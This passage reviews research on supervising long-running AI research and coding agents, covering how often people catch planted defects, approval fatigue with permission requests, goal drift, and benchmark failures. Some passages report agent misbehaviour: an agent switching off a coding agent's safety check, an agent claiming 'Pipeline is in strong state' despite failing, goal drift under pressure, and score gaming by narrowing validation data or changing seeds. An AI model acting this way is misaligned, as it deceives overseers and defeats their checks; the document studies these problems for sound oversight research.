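The check itself also takes effort. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help with reading code raised people's measured workload, regardless of the code's size or their experience. Its proposed explanation is that they had to manage and verify the AI while still working out what the code did.

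*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people catch when they check an agent's code. In the study, 36 people each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed them but had a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality.

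People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although the repair itself must have taken some of the extra time.

Few of the misses came from skipping the check. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the compulsory tests, but in 23 cases the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing the code with a cancelled charge doesn't reveal the defect, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund does, because the balance should be zero. People produced evidence like this in 35 cases, but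 in five of those they failed to see what it meant, and in another four they failed to repair the code.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They chose better what to check, without checking more often. But they also now had reason to expect traps, as one of them said, and researchers rarely get such prompt and reliable feedback. Seeing a visible failure seemed to help only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the actual drop could be much smaller.

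A detection rate of 39% would halve the best interval in the earlier model, which cancels the effect of a twenty-minute check. The researcher with the 27-hour agent would again check every 2.5 hours of human-pace work, but she would lose about 26% instead of 6.5%. The 39% is a rough guide, since the tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

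Scientists' habits suggest that they would miss many hidden defects too. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that 53% of researchers' accounts of how they check AI-written code mentioned running it to see that it produced no errors. Only 19% mentioned reading the code, and 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with a known result. The product-review agent's scripts would have run without errors, even with the wrong step count and the reversed March labels.

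### Approving by habit

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to watch a system less closely once it has worked well for a while. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described becoming "mindless" after seeing that the AI was doing a good job. Permission requests make this more likely because nearly all of them are harmless.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally stopped to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests and that they pay less attention over time, which it called approval fatigue. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97%. A careful reviewer would also approve almost everything if almost everything were safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests.

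A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the classifier. Still, a check that catches so few dangerous commands gives little protection, and almost none after 50 or more requests.

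People who read code carefully don't necessarily read permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so knowing the risk evidently isn't enough to make people check. Careful code reviewers may be relying on that review to catch problems later, but a command that deletes data or exposes a password can leave no trace in the code.

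Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Plans are rarer, come before the work, and let people see what the agent intends to do. They also give people more to disagree with, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone. But plan review clearly has an effect, since people change the outcome about four times in ten.

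### Planning and working with the agent

*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a research tool built around plans of this kind. The researchers first studied the project documents of nine PhD students and let them try a mock-up of an AI assistant. The students wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning and synthesis themselves, and one said that the ideas came from the tinkering.

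In Cocoa, the agent writes a plan into the researcher's document as a list of steps. She can edit, add or delete steps, and assign any of them to herself. The agent then runs the plan one step at a time or straight through, stopping at any step she assigned to herself. She can correct a step's output before the next step uses it, for instance by removing irrelevant papers from search results.

Sixteen researchers each worked on two open questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one with an ordinary chat window. Both used the same agent, built on GPT-4o. Each session lasted about 25 minutes.

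| | Chat | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Share of session spent reading output | 54.1% | 33.6% |
| Share spent correcting output or working on steps | 3.1% | 15.2% |
| Share spent planning | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Ease of steering (median, out of 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Ease of use (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Usefulness (median, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The differences in planning time, ease of use and usefulness could easily be due to chance. The main change with Cocoa was that people spent about five minutes less reading and three minutes more correcting. Some participants ran the plan step by step so that an early mistake wouldn't spread to later steps. But participants didn't rate the results as more useful despite the better steering, and Feng and colleagues didn't measure how many errors they caught.

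In the laboratory, participants gave nearly every step to the agent. When seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own research, they kept more steps for themselves, often the last one. One participant kept the last step because it concerned what was new about the project, and said "I don't trust the agent" with that.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents damages the abilities needed to supervise them. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less able the operator is to step in when it fails.

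They think the damage builds up in stages. An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while following a long, fast-moving log and answering permission requests. To cope, she takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Over time she also does less of the underlying work herself and loses the skill to judge it. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals will reward confident reports that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

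The evidence is much better for some of these stages than for others. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, and Dissanayake and colleagues found that shortcuts are common. As evidence of lasting damage, Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports, research on the loss of skill in other fields, and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this shows that people who supervise research agents become worse at finding errors over months, and Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility.

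Other evidence on changes over time is mixed. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points. Some said they had become less cautious, while others were spending more time asking whether the code was right. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, so a loss of skill would matter. People who often delegated work to agents did about as well as those who rarely did, but a single session can't show whether their skills had declined.

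One reply is that the trouble comes from too many poor checks, and that fewer, better-prepared ones would preserve people's judgement. The 39% rejection rate for plans and the improvement in the second round of the Python experiment both fit this view. Sidecar's list of unstated choices helped six of its 16 users notice unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this reply, and recommend that agents finish a logical unit of work before asking for review and that people write down their own view before they see the agent's.

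They disagree about whether this would be enough. Better checks catch more errors at the time, but nobody has followed people long enough to show that such checks preserve their skills, and someone who checks less often may get even less practice. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want people to regularly do some of the work without AI. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine only returns results to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorize.

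One of their proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the reviewer finds, which would help settle the question. A research group could do this easily. If a colleague secretly changes one setting in each of ten runs and the researcher notices four of the changes, her detection rate for that sort of error is around 40%. Repeating the exercise six months later would show whether the rate had fallen.

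### Reviewing the path as well as the result

An AI safety researcher argued in 2026, in an agenda for studying how people can guide research agents, that open-ended research requires reviewing more than the result. When the goal is known in advance, such as making a script run faster, a person can judge the work by whether the agent met it. Open-ended work, such as finding out why a result looks odd, starts with only a general direction. No test shows when it has gone off course, one early mistake can invalidate every line of work that builds on it, and somebody has to decide which lines to continue. The reviewer therefore needs to know which paths the agent took and which it ignored.

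In the product-review project, the morning report looked reasonable. The person checking would have had to read the list of jobs to see that the agent had made fifteen extra attempts to improve the filtered models and none to improve the others.

The agenda's author had a similar experience when an agent reported that it had got round a coding agent's safety check. The author didn't search the log until a few turns later, and then found that the first agent had just switched the check off. The author also admitted to often picking one of the agent's suggested next steps instead of thinking of a new one, and a person who works this way can make every decision in a project and still contribute very little direction.

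A commenter replied that agents that had good judgement and reported their work faithfully wouldn't need special tools for human guidance. Departing from the original goal can even be the point of research, if the agent has found something more important. The agenda answered that good researchers approach a problem differently from one another, and that nobody would hire a researcher and then not look at the work for months.

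The commenter is probably right about agents with good judgement, but someone first has to establish that an agent has it. A long record of good results may be enough where results are easy to verify. In open-ended work, much of the evidence is in how the agent reached its conclusion. But reading the whole log isn't realistic, as the people Pu and colleagues interviewed struggled to follow even a few minutes of one. A short list of the agent's main decisions and the options it dropped would be easier to review, but if the agent writes the list, the researcher also has to check some entries against the log.

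## How unattended runs go wrong in benchmark tests

In a benchmark of unattended runs, a grader scores what the agent submits, and researchers then read the log to find where the run went wrong. They can spend weeks on a log that a supervisor would have only minutes to read. Their accounts show what a check during the run would have needed to catch, and how early.

Four failures recur in these accounts. An agent misreads the task at the start, gradually drifts from the goal, persists with a weak idea, or submits work that looks finished but doesn't answer the question.

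### Four failures and what a check would have had to catch

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that misread an error message in the first three steps of a run. The agent had to create a shared folder in a particular location. It called sudo, a program that runs commands as administrator, and got an error that no such program existed. It concluded that it lacked permission, created the folder somewhere else, and carefully checked the access rights there. But its second attempt had worked. That command would call sudo only after successfully creating the folder, so the error was evidence that the folder existed. To catch the mistake, a person would have had to read the message more carefully than the agent did.

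*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of drift. The researchers gave an agent six days to design a detector that warns when incoming data has changed in a way that harms a model's accuracy. The agent's early detectors failed, and it spent the rest of the run on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Dropping a failed idea and reporting a negative result are both reasonable, but the researchers had asked for a detector. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says drift is hard to spot in real time because it builds up from actions that each look plausible. A check would have had to compare the agent's current goal with the original instructions, not with its previous step.

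A second agent in the same study persisted with a weak idea. It planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but got some encouraging results from the first and dropped the other two after five hours. When AI reviewers kept rejecting its drafts, it added caveats and ran more tests of the same approach. Kirgis and colleagues had barred the agent from writing before hour 48 unless another AI agent judged that it had explored enough. A person making that judgment could have asked what had happened to the other two methods.

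*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) describes a case where a result only looked finished. The agent had to improve a system that finds captions for images and images for captions. One configuration scored 79% at finding captions and 0.1% at finding images, and another did the reverse. The agent reported the two 79% scores side by side as the results of a single method. Both scores were real, so a program that traces numbers back to the logs would have passed them, as it passed the eight identical results in AutoResearchClaw. Catching the error would have required checking whether one model produced both scores.

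### ResearchGym

Garikaparthi and colleagues built their benchmark from five papers that conferences had singled out in 2025. They kept each paper's data, scoring code and baselines (the existing methods it was compared with) but removed its new method. The agent had to invent a method that beat the baselines. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, mostly the same problem on different datasets. The papers' own scripts score the results, without an AI judge. An agent running on GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours, $10 of model use and one GPU per run.

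The agent beat the strongest baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The one success came on a task about explaining predictions from time series, where the agent found a new method that scored about 7% above the paper's own, averaged over the two main measures.

From the logs of more than 35 runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues drew up a list of long-run failures:

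- *Overconfidence.* The agent commits to a method without basic tests, such as reproducing a baseline.
- *Short-sighted tuning.* It adjusts settings when the results call for a different approach.
- *Non-comparable experiments.* It changes several things at once, or changes the evaluation.
- *Premature convergence.* It keeps patching the first approach that runs.
- *Poor use of time.* It starts expensive jobs before testing the code, or leaves no time for scoring.
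- *Collapse of parallel experiments.* It loses track of what it has tried and what has failed.
- *Context limits.* As the log grows, it makes more faulty tool calls, and its summaries drop important facts.

The overnight product-review run would fit this list. Most of these faults appear in the plan or the first outputs, so a person could catch them within the first hour or so.

In some runs, the agent was given a short description of the idea behind the published method and still fell short of the baselines, so better ideas alone were not enough. One of these runs involved a program that learns from artificial experience. The generator for that experience never worked, and the log showed that it had produced nothing at every checkpoint. The agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395.

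Two commercial coding agents with newer models and twice the time and budget did somewhat better. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex completed 63% of the sub-tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.5 completed 43%, but much the same weaknesses limited their results.

### Where newer models stand

By the summer of 2026, the main problem had shifted from broken code to weak tests and unsupported conclusions. The study with the detector used what Kirgis and colleagues call *shadow evaluations*, in which an agent works on the research question of a finished but unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each of two questions. It repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, because the agent had tested its ideas on small,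 artificial or hand-picked data and drawn conclusions that didn't follow.

Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. In a rerun of the detector question, GPT-5.6 Sol instead spent its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper rather than report failure, which may have pushed the detector run towards its negative result. Still, the errors a supervisor would need to catch in these runs were poor choices of experiment, rather than the faulty code seen in ResearchGym.

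*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test. Ten scientists, most from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and wrote down the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, with no time limit and up to five rounds of reviewing their own work. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, usually because the paper didn't match its code or the recorded results. The table shows five of the nine agents.

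| Model | Integrity conditions met | Other conditions met | Papers passing the whole integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |

The result of zero out of 135 makes the agents look worse than they are, because a single missed condition fails a paper. If meeting 90% of the scientific conditions were enough, GPT-6 Astra would pass the scientific part on 4 of 15 papers. The newest models also perform much better than those from a few months earlier. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which is one reason to be cautious about the ranking.

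The agents had every condition in writing from the start, so vague instructions don't explain the failures. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the logs and found that in 58, the agent had accepted its own work on weak evidence. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four families of functions at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then used the same faulty schedule to write a program that checked whether the experiments were complete. The program reported 41 out of 41 done, and the agent relied on that in its later reviews. Someone comparing the results with the original plan would have found four experiments missing.

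Agents do better when a problem has a definite answer. *Unsatz* (2026) tests scientific discovery without telling agents the form of the answer in advance. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 problems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and none of the other seven agents solved more than 24.

### Measuring drift from a goal

Drift is difficult to measure in research because the goal is rarely exact. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, used a simulated investment fund instead. The agent's instructions set one goal, such as maximizing profit, and some of the available stocks served that goal while the rest served a rival one, such as cutting emissions. News stories and emails from staff and shareholders argued for the rival goal, but none of them told the agent to switch. The score compares φ, the share of the available money that goes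 into the right stocks, with and without this pressure:

$$\text{drift}=\max(0,\ \varphi_{\text{no pressure}}-\varphi_{\text{pressure}})$$

An agent that invests 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it scores 0.2.

All four models tested, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted to some degree. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When they also said that profit was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore emissions, every model drifted significantly less. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In a harder version, the agents had to pursue the rival goal first and then return to their own. The longer they pursued the rival goal, the less completely they returned.

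*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models from 2025. It scored the current portfolio instead of all investments so far, so an agent could return to zero drift by correcting itself. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed practically no drift, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal for 30 steps. Qwen3 and the standard Gemini model mostly continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently, and when the earlier run had spent a long time on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably.

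This is a reason for a researcher whose agent has drifted to start a new session with a clean summary instead of correcting the agent in the old one. Menon and colleagues also replaced the goal in the agent's standing instructions halfway through a run, and the standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 kept pursuing the old goal. No message announced the change, though, so telling the agent outright to change course may work better.

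Run length is one cause of drift, but not the main one. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke their standing instructions more often under pressure that appealed to values such as privacy or security, while the number of steps had a much less consistent effect. According to a survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), agents that run a simulated vending business sometimes fall into loops they rarely recover from, but this isn't clearly related to how full their memory is. Agents can also lose a constraint when they compress old parts of the log to save space, according to the same survey.

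In the fund and coding experiments, outside messages or surroundings pulled the agent away from its task. The product-review agent drifted without any such messages, and so did the agents in the shadow evaluations, which acknowledged the rules on exploration time early in the run but later ignored them. Both of their final papers also exceeded the page limit. The newer models' resistance to persuasion therefore offers only limited reassurance about long research runs.

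### Thirteen million tokens in 129 phases

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later analyzed the detector run in detail. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, far more than a supervisor could read, and 89% of them came from helper agents that the main agent launched. The main agent was a version of Claude Opus (4.8 according to Kirgis and colleagues, 4.7 according to the institute).

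Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe the institute's program for analysing such logs. The program used Claude Opus 4.7 to read each of the main agent's 580 outputs, together with up to three before it and three after it. The model gave each output one label for the kind of research activity, such as experiment design, debugging or writing up, and another for the stage of this particular project. It did this five times per output, and the program kept the most frequent label of each type. Joining neighbouring outputs with the same stage label gave 129 phases.

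The run began with a long stretch of setting up permissions and tools. In the middle, the agent alternated between building tests, evaluating models and trying to disprove its own claims. The last part was nearly all writing and self-review. Together, these two activities used 10.7 million of the 14.5 million tokens that the analysis counted as new work, while coming up with solutions used about 22,000.

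Only 2 of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising", compared with 56 labelled "reflecting". In both "hypothesising" outputs, the agent was planning to derive theory for a detector it had already proposed, and passed the work to a helper.

The five readings agreed completely on 82% of the outputs, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Giving each output a single label also misses ideas that come up in the middle of other work. Kirgis and colleagues counted six distinct approaches in the first fourteen hours, so the agent evidently had more ideas than two labels show. It never changed its approach after that, although more than 100 hours remained. Pilditch and colleagues suggest requiring the agent to compare several candidate methods before it starts drafting.

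The log also contains 57 messages from a human operator, mostly to grant permissions or supply credentials. The study's rules didn't allow the operator to direct the research, so the run had frequent human contact but no human oversight of its direction.

### Would anyone have noticed?

A benchmark of unattended runs can show how often there were problems that a check could have revealed, but not whether a person would have noticed them, because nobody was monitoring the runs.

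The timing of errors suggests that catching them early enough would often be hard. In *Failure as a Process*, annotators examined 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks by models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The median run lasted 27 steps, and the error that decided the outcome came at step 7. From about step 12 the agent could no longer recover by itself, but the first visible sign of trouble appeared only around step 16. In one case, a command to change folders failed without an error message at step 2, and the agent built an entire website in the wrong place before anything looked wrong at step 23. A check at step 10 could have saved most of the work, but only if the person noticed that a command had printed nothing.

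Zhao, Li and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a supervisor by having it read unfinished logs. It identified 29% of the runs that were already past recovery when it knew the task's requirements, and 18% when it knew only the task's name. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but they almost never came before the point of no return. That point only marks where the agent could no longer recover on its own, so a person who spots the error later can still send it back.

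In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, including that the data was hand-picked and that a few failed tests don't prove a detector impossible. But they listed these alongside many minor complaints, and the agents mostly dealt with the minor ones. A person who could say which objection mattered and stop the run until the agent had dealt with it would have added something the reviewers couldn't.

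These tasks, like METR's, are also cleaner than real research. None of them depends on something only a colleague remembers, like the reversed March labels, so real research would have failures of that kind in addition to the ones benchmarks record.

### How much work is wasted, and what recovers it

The failed runs in *Failure as a Process* lasted 42 steps on average. The decisive error came at step 12 on average, so roughly 72% of the steps came after it. Only 18% of the agents stopped soon after the point of no return. Repairing the wrong problem accounted for 39% of the steps wasted beyond that point, more than any other behavior.

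Other measurements are lower because they count something narrower. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026), failed runs that triggered an automatic warning used 47–64% of their tokens after the first warning, depending on task difficulty. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) also included successful runs and classified about 18% of output tokens as waste.

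The clearest record of lost GPU time is a single case from ResearchGym, in which a training job crashed and its log stopped growing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13 the agent looked at the log at least six times, noted that the timestamp was stuck, decided the output was probably delayed, and kept waiting. By 22:13 it had lost more than nine hours. A rule that stops any job whose log hasn't changed for half an hour would have prevented most of that loss without taking up anyone's time.

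Some of the work an agent does after an error can still be useful, although the simple model of checking assumes that all of it is wasted. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) withheld a piece of information from agents and supplied it at different points in the run. When agents received it nine-tenths of the way through office tasks, 22% of their actions up to then had been unnecessary. On shorter tasks made up mostly of tool calls, the figure was 53%. If only 22% of the work after an error is lost, the best interval between checks is about twice as long as the model's formula gives.

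A larger budget does little to help a run that has gone wrong. In ResearchGym, progress levelled off after about nine hours, and giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 brought no improvement. For any given agent, Lee and colleagues found no link between time spent on a paper and the paper's quality. Extra time can even make the result worse. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports agents that found a strong solution early and later replaced it based on unreliable tests, which is a good reason to keep a copy of the best version so far.

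*BAGEN* (2026) stopped runs as soon as the agent predicted that it would fail. This saved 28–64% of the tokens used on failed runs but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Restarting is harder to get right, because it helps only from the right point in a run. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) calculated that restarting failed runs at the best point would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%. But it identified that point afterwards, from measurements of each failed run. When AI judges chose where to restart, success fell by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because they also restarted runs that were going to succeed. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) trained a program to predict failure early in a run, but the agents did better without its intervention in all four settings.

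Extra attempts brought limited gains, as in AutoResearchClaw. In ResearchGym, the average run reached 39% of the published method's score and the best of three reached 76%, but even the best of three beat the baseline on only one task in five. In *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025), agents had to fill in missing code from published experiments. GPT-4o succeeded 35% of the time with one attempt and 48% with five, assuming a perfect judge picked the best. Five independent attempts would have reached about 89%, so GPT-4o tended to fail on the same tasks each time. Newer agents also tend to repeat their results. When GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 retried problems in *Unsatz*, the outcome was the same as the first time on 78% of them.

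One ResearchGym task was to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones. In more than twenty runs, agents gave their methods different names, but every method combined small add-on weights with a penalty for changing whatever earlier learning depended on. Agents are unlikely to vary their approach on their own, so a researcher who launches several runs should give each a different one to try.

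## Reports of particular long runs

Reports of single projects cover far fewer runs than benchmarks do, but some record what a person did and what changed afterwards. Most of the reports come from people who built or ran the system, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

### Eight hours alone, five minutes with a person

In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a simple program for unattended experiments. An agent gets a script that trains a small language model. It edits the script, trains the model for five minutes, and checks one measure of how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the result has improved, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the edit and tries another. Every experiment gets the same five minutes, so the agent can fairly compare a new network design with a new learning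 rate. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour and roughly 100 overnight, according to Garry's List, a site that reposted Karpathy's announcement.

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* (June 2026) applied the loop to a different task. Prolific recruits paid participants for studies, so it has some interest in showing that people's judgement matters. The agent, Claude Opus 4.7, had to train a small language model on pairs of answers so that it would favour the answer with the better label. The metric was the share of unseen pairs on which the model favoured the right answer. An untrained model scores 0.500 by definition. The agent had eight hours and 50 experiment slots of about ten minutes each. Errors in the surrounding program used up five of the slots.

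Nobody looked at the work during those eight hours. The agent adjusted learning rates, optimizer settings and the training objective. Its scores rose from 0.464 to a peak of 0.508 at experiment 18, but it couldn't reproduce that result. Its final recipe scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training.

A researcher then opened a new session with the same model, gave it the full record of the run, and asked it to assess the progress so far and propose something the loop hadn't tried. Claude proposed training with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and dropping training pairs whose two answers had similar ratings. The two changes together gave a score of 0.628. With no further prompting, Claude tried a larger LoRA, which raised the score to 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on this and made no technical suggestions.

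Prolific then retrained the models for about an hour each and showed their answers to 305 people, who made 1,507 comparisons without knowing which model was which.

| Recipe | Metric | Comparisons won against the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.464 | 52.7% (44–61%) |
| Agent's final choice, alone | 0.492 | 52.1% (43–61%) |
| LoRA and filtered data, from the conversation | 0.628 | 66.4% (58–74%) |
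| The same with a larger LoRA | 0.648 | 59.7% (51–68%) |

The raters could barely tell the agent's own recipe from no training, but they preferred both recipes from the conversation. They ranked the smaller LoRA first overall, although the larger one scored higher on the metric. The metric's labels came from GPT-4, and Prolific suspects that the larger LoRA picked up GPT-4's preference for long, structured answers. This explanation remains a guess, because the two LoRAs were too close to separate in direct comparisons. Apart from swapping those two, the metric ranked the four recipes in the same order as the raters did, but a random order would match at least that well one time in six.

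After experiment 10, the agent wrote that the next experiments should try the optimizer, the batch shape, LoRA (the idea that eventually won) or NEFTune (a way of adding noise to the model's input). Over the next 40 slots, it tried all of these except LoRA. A program, or a person with no insight into machine learning, could find that gap by comparing the list of ideas with the list of experiments.

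### Whether it had to be a person

This was one run on one task, and the conversation differed from the loop in several ways. A person typed the request, the request asked for something new, the session started with a fresh memory, and 45 finished experiments were available to learn from. Prolific didn't test these separately, so the gain can't all be attributed to the five minutes. LoRA and the filtered data were also introduced together, and either might account for most of the gain.

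The loop decided whether to keep each change based on a single training run, a weakness that has little to do with supervision. If luck moves each score by about 0.016 either way, roughly what a test on 1,000 pairs would give, the luckiest of 45 equally good recipes would score about 0.035 too high. That is enough to turn a true 0.473 into the peak of 0.508, which the agent spent many later experiments building on. Repeating each record-breaking experiment before accepting it would have taken ten minutes of computing and none of the researcher's attention. But luck of this size can't explain the jump to 0.628, and the raters' preferences also suggest that the improvement was real.

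*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an agent that spent ten weeks and about 2,400 GPU-hours designing an image-recognition network. The agent ran around a hundred experiments one at a time and kept or discarded each change. The paper lists every human intervention. There were seven between the original brief and the decision to stop, and none of them picked an experiment or interpreted a result.

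The agent's progress soon slowed in the first phase. Six of the last 29 experiments in that phase improved accuracy, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. Until then, the agent had changed almost nothing but settings. The researchers then gave it access to published papers and allowed it to change the network's code. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. Several things changed at that point, so access to the papers may not be the only cause of the improvement.

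Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of the agent's caution on the keep-or-discard rule, because a change that needs three steps to produce a gain is discarded after the first. *Barbarians at the Gate* also found that good ideas can look bad halfway through. But the agent also ignored its own advice. Late in the run it wrote in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", then proposed another variation on the same component. By then the researchers had required bold proposals and suggested five examples, but only two of the last 18 experiments helped, adding a total of 0.26 points.

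Since Prolific's request contained no technical knowledge, a timer could have sent it. Prolific suggests scheduling such reviews and calls this the obvious next experiment. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (Qu and Lu, 2026) had already tried something similar on Karpathy's original benchmark. It tested agents under four conditions, with three runs per condition and 30 experiments per run. The numbers below are reductions in the loop's error measure, so larger is better.

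| Review by the same model | Three runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009, 0.008, 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Every five experiments, changing what to try | 0.000, 0.010, 0.009 | 0.006 |
| The same, plus a deeper review that rewrites the search program | 0.065, 0.011, 0.058 | 0.045 |
| Deeper review only | 0.001, 0.063, 0.039 | 0.034 |

The ordinary review didn't help, and in one respect it hindered the agents. Nearly all the large gains came from using fewer examples per training step, which fits more steps into five minutes. The agents always tried more examples first, and that failed. The reviewer then froze the setting because changing it hadn't improved the results, which stopped the agents from trying fewer.

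The deeper review looks better, since four of the six runs that had it found the smaller setting and none of the other six did. But chance may explain part of the gain, because in the last condition the rewritten code never took effect properly and two of its three runs still found the setting. Qu and Lu say that each condition needs at least ten runs.

In Prolific's case, a scheduled review might well have found LoRA if it had started from a fresh session and had to propose a different kind of change. A review that only reshuffled the current options probably wouldn't have. The schedule could also depend on progress. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop that changes how it examines the model when smoothed gains stay below a threshold for several rounds. It first uses a finer diagnosis, then harder problems, then related tasks. One of Qu and Lu's unreviewed agents had 22 rejected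 experiments in a row, so a review after five rejections would have freed the other 17 for something else.

Agents sometimes change course by themselves. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) reports a loop that detected that its measure was no longer informative in its weakest area and changed what its workers had to maximize. This happened in a single campaign, which nobody has repeated. *Rehearse* (2026) describes the opposite tendency, a "confidence cliff" in which a loop's choice of what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as its successes accumulate. If this is common, the earlier argument about easy and hard tasks overstated how strongly a good start supports checking less often.

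### Agents that chase the score

A loop with a single score can also raise that score without improving anything. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) mentions two ways of doing this: narrowing the validation data and changing the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices).

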